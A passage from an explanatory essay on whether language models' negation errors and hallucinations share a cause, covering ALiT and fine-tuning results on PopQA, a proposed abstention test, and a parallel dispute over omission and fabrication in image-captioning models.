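| ALiT | 97 | 100 | 87 | 22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97 | 100 | 8 | 22 |
| Unlikelihood training | 100 | 54 | 75 | 21 |
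| Direct preference optimization | 100 | 43 | 74 | 22 |

(Variety is 100 minus the share of answers that were the most common one for their category.)

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, taught the model to give nearly the same replacement every time. This works unless that replacement is the answer the question rules out. In those cases, fine-tuning lowered the change rate from 34 percent to 19 percent, while ALiT raised it to 40 percent. The other two methods often produced the wrong kind of answer, such as something other than a city.

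ALiT seems at first to separate the two errors cleanly. The model stopped repeating most of its answers, but it still failed to answer about 78 percent of the original PopQA questions correctly. If the weak response to "not" had also caused those failures, strengthening that response should have reduced them.

The study's design weakens that conclusion. The training objective penalized changes on the original questions, so accuracy was stable partly because the training encouraged it. The researchers also did not measure abstention. If the model replaced a thousand false answers with "I don't know", or did the opposite, accuracy would stay at 22 percent, but the hallucination rate would be very different in the two cases. They did not separate associated from unassociated false answers either, so they could have missed a small improvement in one kind.

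The result does show that a model can get much better at handling "not" while answering the same number of ordinary questions correctly. If the two behaviors had been inseparable, the penalty on changes would have blocked the improvement. This rules out a very strong version of the shared-components claim, but two errors with a common origin can still be fixed separately. A stronger test would remove the penalty, allow the model to abstain, and count associated and unassociated hallucinations before and after training.

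### Training a model to abstain

The reverse test would train a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge and then score it on negated questions. Cheang and colleagues have already done the first step with their refusal training. Adding pairs of original and negated questions to their experiment would show whether the trained model also became less likely to give the same answer, such as "Madrid", to both questions in a pair.

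If the two errors are separate, training a model to notice gaps in its knowledge should do little to reduce negation errors. A model that makes a negation error about the capital of Spain may still know the capital, in which case it has no gap to notice. If negation errors did fall, that would be evidence that the model had learned a more general habit of checking.

Researchers would first have to change the scoring. Under the usual measures, a model that answers the original question with "Madrid" and the negated one with "I don't know" no longer counts as repeating its answer. Its negation blindness score improves and its answer change rate could rise, even if it has only become more reluctant to answer strange questions. The test would need to count abstentions separately and include negated multiple-choice questions that the model must answer.

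### A similar dispute about image models

Researchers who study models that describe images have had a similar argument about two other errors. Omission means failing to report an object that is in the picture, and fabrication means reporting one that isn't. According to *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the usual view is that both errors have a common cause, which is relying too much on statistical patterns in the training data.

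Visual contrastive decoding is a remedy that compares a model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted one. In a test using yes/no questions about objects, it reduced omissions in LLaVA-1.5-7B but increased fabrications.

Examples from Si and colleagues suggest why. When the model wrongly answered that a picture contained no spoon, some of its attention heads had focused on the spoon, so the information was available but had too little influence on the answer. When it wrongly reported a sink beside a toilet, it had treated part of the toilet as evidence of a sink, since the two often appear together. Si and colleagues conclude that low confidence causes omissions and false associations cause fabrications.

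The trade-off alone doesn't prove that the errors have two causes, because any change that makes a model say "yes" more often will reduce omissions and increase fabrications, even if both come from the same poor reading of the image. In the researchers' own experiment, strengthening attention to the regions the model already focused on pushed it towards "yes" whether or not the object was there, and strengthening attention to the other regions pushed it towards "no".

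Negation repairs carry the same risk, and a single error rate could hide it by improving while one of the errors got worse.
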